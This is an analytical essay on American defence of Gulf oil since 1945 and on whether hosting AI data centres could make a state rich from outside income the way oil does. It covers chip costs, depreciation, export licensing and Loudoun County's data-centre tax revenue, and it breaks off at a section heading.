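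On the first convoy, in July 1987, the tanker Bridgeton hit an Iranian mine. The warships then sailed behind it, because a huge tanker could survive a second mine better than they could. In April 1988, after a mine nearly sank an American frigate, the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms and warships. That July, an American cruiser mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Escorting ships had led the United States into fighting Iran directly. This was entanglement in the ordinary sense, although competition with the Soviet Union had drawn the Americans in as much as Kuwait's oil had.

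### The 1991 war

On 24 July 1990, as Iraqi troops gathered at Kuwait's border, a State Department spokeswoman told reporters that the United States had no defence treaty with Kuwait and no special security commitment to it. Iraq invaded on 2 August.

President George H. W. Bush first sent troops to defend Saudi Arabia, whose independence he called a vital American interest. The UN Security Council authorised force to free Kuwait in November 1990, and Congress did so in January 1991. American and allied aircraft bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks, and a ground attack then drove them out of Kuwait in about a hundred hours. The United States had promised Kuwait nothing, yet it did far more for Kuwait than it had done for Saudi Arabia in any crisis that Truman's letter might have covered.

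Oil was a large part of the reason Bush sent troops. Iraq and Kuwait together held about a fifth of the world's known reserves, and Saudi Arabia held another quarter. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Location of Key Oil Outlets Due Bigger Role in U.S. Strategy* described the main danger as a sudden price shock that a power dominating Gulf oil could impose. But Iraq had also annexed an entire UN member state, which hardly ever happens, and was trying to build nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union no longer opposed American action, so Bush could respond to all of this at once. It is hard to say whether he would have sent half a million troops for a country with no oil, though few presidents have done so.

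Kuwait signed a formal defence cooperation agreement with the United States in September 1991, after the Gulf War, and Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE followed over the next few years. The agreements gave American forces access to bases and places to store equipment. They did not commit the United States to defend these countries in the way that NATO's treaty commits it to defend its allies.

### The attack on Abqaiq

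On 14 September 2019 drones and cruise missiles hit the Khurais oil field and Abqaiq, the Saudi plant that prepares much of the kingdom's crude for export. The attack stopped production of 5.7 million barrels a day, about half of Saudi output and 5 per cent of the world's supply. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed responsibility. The American and Saudi governments blamed Iran, which denied it.

The American response to the attacks suggests that oil alone did not guarantee protection. President Trump told reporters that he had not promised to protect the Saudis. He tightened sanctions on Iran, sent another 3,000 troops to the Gulf and modestly reinforced Saudi air defences, but did not order a military strike on Iran. According to the Baker Institute's *The US Response to Attacks on Persian Gulf Oil Infrastructure*, Amin Nasser, the chief executive of Saudi Aramco, complained in London that the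 lack of international resolve might embolden the attackers.

Carter's words did not clearly cover the case, since Iran was not an outside force and nobody had seized any territory. The need to respond also became less urgent. Oil rose by nearly 15 per cent on the first day of trading, but Aramco drew on its stocks and repaired the plant quickly, and most of the rise had gone within about two weeks. The United States was by then producing about as much petroleum as it used. In late December a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and within about a week Trump had ordered air strikes on an Iranian-backed militia and the killing of Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general. This suggests that he was willing to take risks with Iran, but that the damage to Saudi oil had not been enough to make him do so.

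### How much oil explains

In *A crude bargain*, Inwook Kim (2019) tries to explain why some oil states get more protection than others. He uses the term petro-alignment for an exchange in which a great power offers security and an oil state gives up some freedom over its oil policy. The great power chooses among four levels of protection: security guarantee, strategic alignment, strategic favor and neglect.

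An oil producer's market power and location decide the level of security commitment it receives. In his doctoral dissertation, *Crude Security*, Kim sorts producers by their share of the market and their spare capacity, meaning wells that they could open quickly but normally leave shut. A "price-stabilizer" has enough of both to calm the world market, a "price-upsetter" can disturb it, and a "price-follower" can do neither. He measures location by how many great powers can use military force there. An oil state within reach of a rival great power is more likely to need help, and its patron has more to lose if the rival gets there first.

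Kim compares Saudi Arabia with Kuwait between 1970 and 1991, and Azerbaijan with Ecuador between 1990 and 2013. His account helps explain why Washington cared much more about Saudi Arabia than about most other producers. For decades the kingdom has held most of the world's spare production capacity, so it could replace supplies lost elsewhere, and it was close to the Soviet Union. The account is less able to explain 1973, when Saudi Arabia raised prices and still kept its patron. It also rests on a few cases that Kim chose, and it does not claim that oil is the only cause, since location is one of his two causes.

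Oil can also bring war. Jeff Colgan (2013), in *Oil, Conflict, and U.S. National Interests*, estimates that between a quarter and a half of wars between states since 1973 had some link to it. He identifies eight ways in which this happens:

- A state tries to seize another's oil reserves.
- Oil income protects an aggressive leader, such as Saddam Hussein, from opposition at home and makes him readier to take risks abroad.
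- A civil war in an oil state draws in other countries.
- Oil money pays for insurgents elsewhere, as Iran's did for Hezbollah in Lebanon.
- Other powers fight to stop one state from dominating the oil market, which is how Colgan classifies the American war over Kuwait.
- States clash over shipping lanes and pipelines.
- Foreign workers in oil states cause resentment that helps groups such as al-Qaida to recruit.
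- An importer that wants an oil state's favour blocks international action on security.

Colgan's estimate includes any war in which at least one of these mechanisms played a part. The number of wars that would not have happened without oil must be smaller, and it can't be worked out from his figure. The tanker escorts of 1987 and 1988 fall under the shipping-lane mechanism. They arose from the Iran–Iraq war, in which oil income helped both leaders to keep fighting.

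Colgan himself thinks people exaggerate the danger of wars to seize oil fields. Emily Meierding makes the fuller case in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), which examines a century of conflicts that others had called oil wars and finds none that a state started mainly to grab oil. She argues that conquest is a poor way to get oil because the fighting may wreck the wells, the local population may resist, other countries may impose sanctions or intervene, and oil companies will not invest in fields whose ownership is in dispute. The closest cases are Japan's attack on the Dutch East Indies in 1941 and 1942 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. In both, she argues, leaders believed the United States was already strangling their country and took the oil as a last resort.

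If Meierding is right that states hardly ever go to war to seize oil, the United States spent decades guarding against an unlikely threat. A sceptic could answer that such wars were rare because the United States was on guard. But some of the fear clearly rested on bad information. According to Roger Stern's *Oil Scarcity Ideology in US National Security Policy, 1909-1980* (2012), forecasts that oil would soon run out repeatedly led American officials to assume that rivals were after other people's supplies, and every one of those forecasts was wrong. The historian Ervand Abrahamian told IranWire that the Soviets seem to have had little interest in the region after 1921 as long as it had no Western bases. A patron may therefore act for a long time on mistaken beliefs about a resource.

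Oil explains quite well why the Gulf got so much American attention when other poor and thinly populated regions did not, but it is worse at explaining the timing of American security promises. The oil was there throughout, but the United States made its promises when a rival power seemed to be expanding its influence: in 1950 during the Korean War, in 1980 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and in 1987 when Kuwait turned to Moscow.

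### What the defence cost

The American government kept no account of what it spent on defending Gulf oil, because the same ships and troops also serve other purposes, so outsiders have had to estimate it. Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, put the cost at about $50 billion a year, which the Baker Institute (2018) considers one of the most credible estimates. He counted the continuing cost of keeping forces ready for and based in the region, but not specific operations such as the campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq.

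Stern took a different approach in a 2010 article in the journal *Energy Policy*. He used the positions of American aircraft carriers to work out how much of the country's military effort went to the Gulf, and assigned the Gulf a matching share of costs. His total for 1976 to 2007 was $6.8 trillion in 2008 dollars, or more than $200 billion a year. The two estimates differ mostly in what they count. If the United States had left the Gulf, it might have kept many of the same carriers for Asia, in which case O'Hanlon's lower figure is closer to what it would have saved.

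Even the lower figure, $50 billion a year, looks large beside the oil that Americans bought. In 2008 the United States imported about 2.4 million barrels a day from the Gulf, so the cost was roughly $57 a barrel. Spread over the 17 million or so barrels a day that passed through the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's only outlet to the sea, the cost was about $8 a barrel. Americans were paying to protect a supply that mostly went to other countries, which seldom shared the bill. The 1991 war was an exception. It cost about $61 billion, and allies, chiefly Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany, paid around $54 billion of it.

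### Why oil was worth defending

It made sense to pay for other countries' supply because oil has, in effect, one world price. Tankers can sail to whoever pays most, so a shortage anywhere raises the price everywhere. The Arab producers' embargo in 1973 could not keep oil out of the United States, because companies sent Arab oil to other customers and replaced it with oil from elsewhere. But Americans still paid the higher price, as everyone did. For the same reason, producing more oil at home gave them limited protection. Colgan argues that as long as the market remains integrated, a country's total consumption matters far more than its imports.

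People also cannot quickly replace oil. Drivers, airlines and shipping companies own machines that run on it and take years to change. Suppose that a 10 per cent rise in price cuts consumption by 1 per cent within a few months, a larger response than most economists estimate. If the world then loses 5 per cent of its supply, the price has to rise by about 50 per cent before people use 5 per cent less. Stocks and spare capacity can fill the gap for a while, which is why the loss of that much oil at Abqaiq did so little lasting harm, but they help less in a longer crisis. The war with Iran that began in February 2026 affected about a fifth of the world's daily supplies, and prices rose by more than 35 per cent, according to Rigzone's *Kuwait to Look at Expanding Global Oil Storage*.

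Finally, nobody can move an oil field. Kuwait's production fell by 53 per cent in March 2026 because it could export only through Hormuz, as The National's *Kuwait's stubborn geography forces a new playbook for its energy sector* (2026) reported. Saudi Arabia did better because it has a pipeline that can carry 7 million barrels a day from Abqaiq to the Red Sea, according to Argus Media. Because the fields could not be moved, American planners in the 1940s had to choose between holding them, losing them and wrecking them. They also knew that the fields would matter for a long time. Ghawar, the giant Saudi field that feeds Abqaiq, was discovered in 1948 and is still producing.

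## A one-gigawatt AI cluster compared with an oil field

An oil field such as Ghawar can earn its owner money for most of a century, but AI chips are out of date within a few years, and the data centre's owner has to buy new ones from abroad. Published prices are enough to estimate roughly what each asset earns its host and what happens to the host if the supply of chips stops.

### Selling electricity to a data centre

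Suppose a foreign company builds a data centre that draws one gigawatt continuously, and the host country only sells it electricity. A year has 8,760 hours, so the host sells 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At $50 per megawatt-hour, it receives $438 million a year. Now suppose the host instead owns an oil field that pumps a million barrels a day, and each barrel costs $10 to produce and sells for $70. The rent is $60 on each of 365 million barrels, or $21.9 billion a year, which is fifty times the electricity revenue.

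Those are round numbers, and current prices differ. Jesse Marks of AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, reports in *The Landlord Question* that Saudi Arabia charges cloud companies $48 per megawatt-hour and industrial customers $53. Epoch AI's cost model of a typical American AI data centre uses an average of $83.40. The highest price here, $150, comes from *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an account of estimates by Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein. Brent crude, the main international benchmark for oil, closed at $91.63 a barrel on 4 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Oil falls after US employment declines, crude inventories build* (2026). Its price has swung widely this year because of the war with Iran, and Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 2.07% to Settle at $96.57* (2026) gives the low and the high.

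| What the host sells | Price | Host's yearly income |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Saudi cloud tariff | $48 per MWh | $0.42 billion |
| Electricity, US average | $83.40 per MWh | $0.73 billion |
| Electricity, Bernstein's assumption | $150 per MWh | $1.31 billion |
| Oil, January 2026 low | $59.96 a barrel | $18.2 billion |
| Oil, 4 December 2026 | $91.63 a barrel | $29.8 billion |
| Oil, March 2026 high | $118.35 a barrel | $39.5 billion |

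The oil field earns between 14 and 94 times as much as the electricity, depending on the prices assumed. This understates the gap, because the oil figures are rent and the electricity figures are revenue. If the host spends $40 per megawatt-hour to generate power that it sells for $50, its rent on the gigawatt is $88 million a year. The rent could also be negative, if the host sells power for less than it costs to generate. Marks points out that a state can absorb the difference between its published tariff and its real cost while data centres use 1 per cent of the country's electricity, but that this becomes expensive if they use 11 per cent, the share in one Saudi forecast for 2030.

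The assumed cost of $10 a barrel suits the big Gulf fields. A field with costs of $40 a barrel would still earn $18.8 billion a year at December's price.

Andersen and Ross found oil's clearest political effect at an income level equivalent to about $8 billion a year for a country of ten million. To earn that much by selling electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour, a host would have to supply about 18 gigawatts of data centres, nearly ten times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Taxes and land leases would add some income, but a host that mainly sells power is very unlikely to become a rentier state.

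### Owning the chips and renting them out

The host could earn far more by owning the data centre and the chips, but it would have to pay for them first. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. About $30 billion of this is for chips, servers and networking equipment, and $14 billion is for the building, cooling and electrical equipment. The whole site draws somewhat more than a gigawatt because cooling also uses power.

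In its separate cost model, Epoch AI estimates that such a data centre costs its owner about $8.5 billion a year, including electricity, staff, repairs, the gradual replacement of equipment, and a normal return on investment. Anything the owner earns above that is rent in the same sense as the oil field's $60 a barrel.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt costs about $50 billion and can bring in $40 billion a year, or $40 million per megawatt. In *Adding It Up*, the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared that revenue with prices that data centre companies had disclosed to investors, and found that only very short contracts pay so much. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported about $40 million per megawatt for contracts of three to six months. IREN, a smaller competitor, reported more than $20 million for three-year contracts.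 Contracts of five years or longer paid between $9.7 million and $18.7 million.

The table scales these prices up to a gigawatt and subtracts Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly cost. It uses three estimates because Epoch AI found that the cost depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. The cost is $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years, $8.5 billion in the main estimate and $7 billion if it lasts seven years.

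| Contract | Yearly revenue | Surplus, three-year life | Surplus, main estimate | Surplus, seven-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IREN to Microsoft, five years | $9.7 billion | –$3.3 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Average at Nscale, five years or more | $13.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $5.0 billion | $6.5 billion |
| IREN to Nvidia, five years | $18.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.2 billion | $11.7 billion |
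| IREN, three years | $20 billion | $7.0 billion | $11.5 billion | $13.0 billion |
| CoreWeave, three to six months | $40 billion | $27.0 billion | $31.5 billion | $33.0 billion |

A gigawatt of chips can thus earn about as much as a million barrels a day, but only if the owner rents out all of it, all year, at short-contract prices. On the five-year contracts, it earns between 4 and 34 per cent of the oil field's current rent. These are American prices, and the companies do not all measure a megawatt in the same way. Cape Fear Advisors notes that CoreWeave has not disclosed whether its figure counts only the servers' power.

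A host with enough chips could still pass Andersen and Ross's threshold. Abu Dhabi plans a five-gigawatt campus, which depends on terms it has agreed with the United States and American companies. If the state owned every chip there, the five-year contracts would give it a surplus of $6 billion to $51 billion a year. The top of that range is comparable to an oil state's income. So the rentier prediction depends largely on whether the host owns the chips and whether today's rental prices last.

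There are reasons to doubt that high rental prices for chips will last. Oil rent lasts because few places have cheap oil, but anyone with money, electricity and an export licence can buy chips, and high rental prices give them a reason to. Rental prices rose this year because demand for AI outran supply, and CoreWeave told investors it had raised its prices by about 25 per cent in July. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers in recent weeks. The best-paid contracts are also the easiest to leave. Anthropic and Google have agreed to rent chips from SpaceX until 2029, but after an initial period either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

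Cheap electricity saves the owner of a cluster little. Marks cites an estimate by KAPSARC, a Saudi research centre, that the kingdom's low electricity tariffs cut the total cost of a data centre by 30 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's model, in which electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of the $8.5 billion cost. Free electricity would save 7 per cent, and Saudi tariffs would save less than 3. Cheap borrowing matters more. IREN borrows at about 7.1 per cent for its Microsoft contract and at 9 per cent for customers with weaker credit. On $44 billion, that difference comes to more than $800 million in the first year. A Gulf state's advantage in computing therefore comes mostly from the oil money it has already saved.

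### Who keeps the profit

Most of the $44 billion leaves the host country before the data centre earns anything. If the data centre uses Nvidia chips, Nvidia receives the largest share. In recent years it has kept 70 to 75 per cent of its revenue after production costs, so if it receives half of the $30 billion for equipment, its gross profit is at least $10.5 billion per gigawatt. It has to pay for research out of that, but it gets the money when it delivers the chips, whatever happens to them afterwards.

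TSMC, which makes the chips, gets much less, even though it has almost no competition for this work. Rasgon estimates that it receives about $1.1 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia's processors, or 2.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of the data centre. At a gross margin of around 60 per cent, its gross profit is about $0.7 billion. Its near-monopoly would probably let it charge more, and doubling its price would add only about 3 per cent to the cost of the data centre.

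Some of Nvidia's profit could move elsewhere. Google and Amazon already design their own chips, with help from companies that accept lower margins. Rasgon calculates that at margins of about 50 per cent, the same budget would buy nearly 19 per cent more racks of servers. The gain would go mainly to the operators and to suppliers of memory, buildings and power equipment, who would sell more.

Over five years, the designer makes roughly $10 billion, the factory less than $1 billion, and a company that owns the data centre and rents it out on long contracts $6 billion to $51 billion. A host that only supplies the electricity, at a margin of $10 per megawatt-hour, makes about $0.4 billion. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the owner's is net of the cost of capital and the others are not, but the ranking is clear enough. In oil, host governments moved from the bottom of the equivalent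 ranking to the top in the 1970s by taking over the fields.

### How long the chips last

All of the owner's figures depend on a chip's service life, which people define differently. It can end when the chip fails, when the chip earns less than its electricity costs, or when a newer chip would make better use of the same electricity and space, even if the old one is still profitable.

A company's reported profit also depends on its depreciation schedule, the period over which it spreads the cost of a purchase. A company that buys $30 billion of equipment and expects it to last six years records a cost of $5 billion a year. If it expects three years, it records $10 billion, and its reported profit is $5 billion lower in each of those years, although it has paid the same amount of cash. In 2020 the big cloud companies generally assumed that servers would last three or four years. By 2024 Microsoft,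 Google and Amazon had all moved to six. Amazon went back to five for some of its equipment from January 2025, citing the faster pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its schedule to five and a half years in the same month.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused the big technology companies of inflating their profits in this way. He argued that Nvidia's chips and servers have a product cycle of two to three years, so depreciating them over five or six is too slow. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers' schedules of four to six years reflected how long they used the chips, and that the A100, released in 2020, was still in heavy use. But in March 2025 Huang had joked that once the new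 Blackwell chips shipped in volume, nobody would take the previous generation even for free.

Rental prices for old chips are better evidence than either side's argument, and so far they support Nvidia. An H100 rented for as much as $8 an hour during the 2023 shortage and for $2 to $3 two years later, which looked like the rapid decline that Burry described. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) found that rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. CoreWeave has also renewed a contract for its old A100s for three years, on terms that it would normally give for one year. If that contract runs its course, chips of a 2020 design will still be earning money in 2029.

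That evidence comes from a period of shortage, so it shows what old chips are worth when customers can't get enough new ones. In a calmer market their value should fall steadily. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. If rental prices fell to match, a chip would earn 46 per cent of its original rent after three years and 27 per cent after five. A gigawatt that started at the Nscale average of $13.5 billion would earn $3.6 billion after five years, still about six times the cost of its electricity. An owner with power to spare would keep such chips running, but one whose site has only one gigawatt would probably replace them, because newer chips do much more with the same power.

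Physical failure seems to matter less, though public data is scarce. Some of the best comes from Meta's 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models. While Meta trained the largest model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips or chip memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9 per cent of the chips would have a fault each year. If every fault were permanent, a quarter of the cluster would be gone after three years and nearly two-fifths after five. Technicians can repair or restart many faulty chips, so the true loss must be smaller. But chips may fail more often as they age, which 54 days of data could not show.

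Three years looks too short a lifetime for the current generation of chips, and six looks defensible while demand is this strong. The uncertainty matters to a host because IREN's contract with Microsoft makes money if the chips last as long as in Epoch AI's main estimate, but loses $3.3 billion a year if they last three years.

### The yearly replacement bill

Abu Dhabi's campus begins with Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Replacing the whole cluster every three years would cost its owner $10 billion a year, and replacing it every five years would cost $6 billion a year.

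But the building and the electrical equipment outlast the chips. If the cluster has the same mix of costs as Epoch AI's typical data centre, about $20 billion of the $30 billion is for equipment that ages quickly. Replacing only that equipment would cost $6.8 billion a year on a three-year cycle and $4.1 billion on a five-year one. For all five gigawatts, the cost would be $20 billion to $34 billion a year, compared with the UAE's annual GDP of about $550 billion.

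The oil field in the first calculation costs $3.65 billion a year to keep going, at $10 a barrel, so the amounts are not wildly different. But the field brings in $33 billion of sales at December's price, while the cluster brings in $10 billion to $19 billion on a long contract. The host can also buy drilling equipment and expertise from several countries, but it buys the best AI chips from American companies, and each new order needs the American government's permission.

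### Three years without new chips

If the United States stopped granting licences to a host that already had one gigawatt of chips, those chips would keep working, but the host's share of the world's computing power would shrink as the rest of the world bought new ones.

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts amounted to 1.7 million. At that ratio, one gigawatt was equivalent to about 0.9 million H100s, or 4.5 per cent of the world's stock. If the world's stock grows by a factor *g* each year and the host's stays the same, the host's share after *t* years is its starting share divided by *g* to the power *t*.

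Estimates of *g* differ. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measured growth by a factor of 2.6 over the latest year. Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found an average factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. The newest sales figures, in Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, are closer to Li's estimate. They show the computing power sold each quarter growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The table adds a slower case, a factor of 2 a year, because AI spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year and may not be able to keep rising this fast.

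| World growth per year | Share at cut-off | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.56% |
| 2.6 times | 4.5% | 1.7% | 0.67% | 0.26% |
| 3.3 times | 4.5% | 1.4% | 0.41% | 0.13% |

At the current rate, three years without new chips would reduce the host's share to about one-eighteenth of what it was. If 9 per cent of its chips also broke each year and it could not replace them, its share would be 0.19 per cent instead of 0.26 per cent. Almost all of the loss would still come from other countries' growth.

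The decline can be even faster in practice. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch AI data from July 2026 showing that 12 million H100-equivalents made up about 27 per cent of the world's installed AI compute. That implies a world total of some 44 million, of which a gigawatt from the end of 2025 would already have been down to 2 per cent. The 2 per cent is a rough figure, because growth from 20 million to 44 million in seven months is well above any of the measured rates. Li also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6 times in a year because new chips are especially good at that work. At that rate, the host's share of this capacity would fall to about a hundredth of its initial level in three years.

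An oil producer in the same position would lose far less. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that world oil output would fall by about 8 per cent a year if all investment in existing fields stopped. At that rate, a country that lost access to new equipment would still produce 78 per cent of its former output after three years, and world demand for oil would have barely changed.

Even as the host's share fell, its chips would do as much arithmetic as on the day the supply stopped, and they could run better AI models as developers found ways to get more from the same hardware. A government that wanted AI only for its hospitals and ministries might manage quite well for years. The cut-off would mainly hurt a host that sold computing power in competition with others or wanted to train leading models of its own.

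### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power shifts from foreign companies to host governments. Before a company invests, it can go elsewhere, so a government that wants a mine or an oil field has to offer low taxes and generous terms. Once the company has sunk its shafts and built its pipelines, it can't take them away. By then the risk has gone, the profits are visible, and local people have learned how to run the operation. The government demands more, and the company usually pays because a smaller profit is better than abandoning the investment. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original deal goes out of date once the investment succeeds. Soon after his book appeared, oil-producing governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s, which fitted his account very well.

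A host could try the same thing with a data centre. Marks thinks the host would be in a strong position, with more power as a landlord than an oil producer has. An oil customer can switch to another seller, but a company that rents a data centre has its data, its models and its customers' traffic there, and moving them is costly.

His own account of the market weakens this argument. He describes inference as work that moves easily to wherever it is cheapest, and says the Gulf has many more contracts for inference than for training, which is harder to move. Tenants can copy a trained model to another country over a cable. They would have to leave the chips behind, but tenants on short contracts did not pay for them.

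The host has better leverage through the price of electricity. Akimitsu's point that a small input can rise sharply in price without affecting the final product applies here too. If the host doubled its price from $50 to $100 per megawatt-hour, an operator with a constant load of one gigawatt would pay another $438 million a year, about 5 per cent of its total costs. Few operators would give up a finished building over that. The host could gain a good deal this way, although even $150 per megawatt-hour would bring it only $1.3 billion a year.

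Seizing the cluster would earn a host much less than seizing an oil field. Suppose a host seizes a gigawatt of two-year-old chips that rented for $13.5 billion a year when new. If their rental value falls in step with the improvement in new chips, they would earn about $19 billion over the next three years, before running costs, and very little after that. The real figure would be lower, because American customers would leave and the host would get no new chips. The owner of the oil field earns more than $19 billion in rent every eight months at December's price, and can expect to do so for decades.

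Chips may reverse Vernon's bargain. The host invests in power stations, grid connections, desalination plants for cooling water and perhaps the buildings, all of which last for decades but are worth little to it without new chips. Saudi Arabia is paying for much of this itself through its sovereign wealth fund, an infrastructure fund and its energy ministry. Every few years, as the chips age, the host has to persuade the supplier to send new ones, and the supplier can ask for more in return because the host can't take its investment elsewhere.

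In 1987 the political scientist Stephen Kobrin tested Vernon's idea on foreign-owned factories in developing countries and did not find the steady shift of power towards governments that had occurred in mining and oil. Companies that kept bringing in new technology kept their bargaining power. AI chips are an extreme case, because they improve quickly and few companies can supply them. The reversal would be weaker if Chinese chips became a good substitute, or if American suppliers needed the host's power and land as much as the host needed their chips.

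### Is a short-lived asset worth defending?

A short service life may also make the cluster less important to a patron. If a rival had captured the Saudi oil fields in 1950, the West would have lost them for as long as the rival stayed, and the oil would have lasted for decades. An army that captured a data centre would get chips that lost value every month, and it would have no supplier to replace them. If bombs destroyed the chips, the owner would lose only a few years of use. At the current rate of growth, the world adds as much computing power as a one-gigawatt cluster built in 2025 in about 17 days.

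However, the company or country using the cluster may not be able to wait for a replacement. Other buyers have usually already ordered the next 17 days' worth of chips. Installing new chips can take only weeks, but replacing a destroyed substation or building takes much longer. In a close race between AI developers, or between the United States and China, losing even a few months might decide who reaches some important capability first, which was not a concern with oil in 1990.

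How far an attack on a cluster would set back its user depends on how much other computing power the user has. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025. Losing one of its 1.9 gigawatts then would have set it back about six and a half months. Outside forecasters expect it to have 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and losing one gigawatt out of five would set it back only about two months. A patron that cares about the AI race therefore has a strong reason to protect a cluster that holds a large part of a leading developer's computing power, but it could also spread the chips over more places, which is cheaper than defending the cluster.

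## What Loudoun County, Ireland and Saudi Arabia earn from data centres

A government that hosts data centres can tax the companies that own the chips, even if it owns none itself. Loudoun County, Virginia, has more data centres than anywhere else in the world and gets almost half of its local tax revenue from them. Ireland also hosts many data centres and collects very large sums in tax from American technology companies, but the two are less connected than they seem. Saudi Arabia is spending oil money to become a host.

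### Loudoun County's tax on servers

Loudoun lies just west of Washington, next to Fairfax County, where network companies exchanged traffic at a hub in the 1990s. City Journal reports that, by some estimates, half the world's internet data once passed through that hub. Loudoun's first data centre opened in 1997, according to *Data Centers in Loudoun*, a history by the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group. Three years later the county's zoning administrator classed data centres as office parks. Companies could then build them "by right", meaning that officials approved, without a public hearing, any plan that met the code. The county's data centres needed one gigawatt of power in 2018 and 5.33 gigawatts in 2025.

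Loudoun County taxes land and buildings at $0.805 per $100 of value, the same rate homeowners pay. It taxes the equipment inside data centres at $4.15 per $100, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*. Buddy Rizer, the county's director of economic development, told WUSA9 that the equipment tax brings in more. He expects data centres to bring in $1.2 billion a year in total, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*.

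That is about $225 million per gigawatt, two and a half times the $88 million a host might make by selling the electricity at a margin of $10 per megawatt-hour. New AI clusters could bring in much more. A gigawatt of them holds about $30 billion of equipment, and a 4.15 per cent tax on that would be $1.2 billion, as much as the county now collects from all its data centres. The actual tax would be well below that, because assessors value equipment at less than its purchase price. They also mark it down each year, so the county's income depends heavily on how new the machines are.

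WUSA9 calculated that data centres provided at least 29 per cent of Loudoun's projected tax revenue in the 2023 fiscal year. For the 2027 fiscal year, which began in July 2026, the Loudoun Coalition, a citizens' group, put their share at 45 per cent of local taxes and 69 per cent of the growth in those taxes in its *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). Other published shares range from a third to a half, mainly because people divide by different totals. All of them are well below the 90 per cent of budget revenue that the Arab oil states got from oil in the 1980s.

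Loudoun nonetheless meets a good part of Beblawi's definition of a rentier state. The money comes from outside companies, it goes straight to the government, and few people earn it. The Loudoun Chamber, a business lobby, says in its *Talking Points* that data centres directly employed 4,000 people in 2021, in a county of more than 400,000. It also counts 6,686 construction jobs and 12,197 jobs that the industry supported in other ways. The revenue comes to roughly $2,700 per resident, whereas Andersen and Ross found that oil's political effect was clearest above about $800 of production per person in today's money.

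### What the money bought

The county has used the money to cut its property tax rate by 48 cents per $100 in 13 years, Rizer says, and to build 32 schools, including a $144 million high school. It is also cutting the tax on cars. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data center alley has lessons to teach* (2025), Rizer says data centres generate more than three times as much taxable value per square foot as the next best kind of development. The article puts the county's reserves at $1.4 billion, more than five times Atlanta's.

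Public spending in Loudoun County has risen as it does in an oil boom. According to the Loudoun Coalition, county departments' budgets grew by an average of 10 per cent a year from 2023 to 2027. The newest budget adds 188 posts and raises sheriff's deputies' pay by an average of 8.75 per cent.

Residents still pay a good deal of tax. The average homeowner's bill will rise by about $141 this year because houses are worth more, although the rate has not changed. Bills would be higher without the data centres, but that is probably a weaker reason for loyalty than the one held by Kuwaiti families who sold land to the ruler in the 1950s and knew exactly who had made them rich.

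### The county's worries about dependence

The equipment tax is hard to forecast. One year the county overestimated its income because companies upgraded their machines more slowly than it had assumed, mostly for lack of grid capacity. The next year it forecast cautiously and took in more than expected. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund* describes the budget managers' response, a plan to set aside more than $70 million against sudden falls in revenue. The county's elected board of supervisors created the fund in 2023, and Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* lists a contribution of $47.7 million to it. The fund is a small version of what Norway does with oil money, though $47.7 million is only about two weeks of data centre revenue.

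The 2027 budget goes further by paying for more of the county's roads, schools and offices out of current taxes. It allots $1.25 billion over six years, up from $903 million in an earlier six-year plan, so borrowing rises by only 3 per cent while the whole programme grows by 13 per cent. The Loudoun Coalition attributes the supervisors' unanimous support partly to their recognition that the building boom will end. One supervisor, Juli Briskman, said in July 2026 that the county had "become fiscally over reliant on data centers", according to States Newsroom's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026).

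The rulers of an oil state seldom have to say such things in public. Briskman was responding to residents who, she said, had been begging the board to act. She agreed that the money had paid for schools, housing and a $16 million crisis centre, but said residents did not think this made up for the harm.

### How residents turned against data centres

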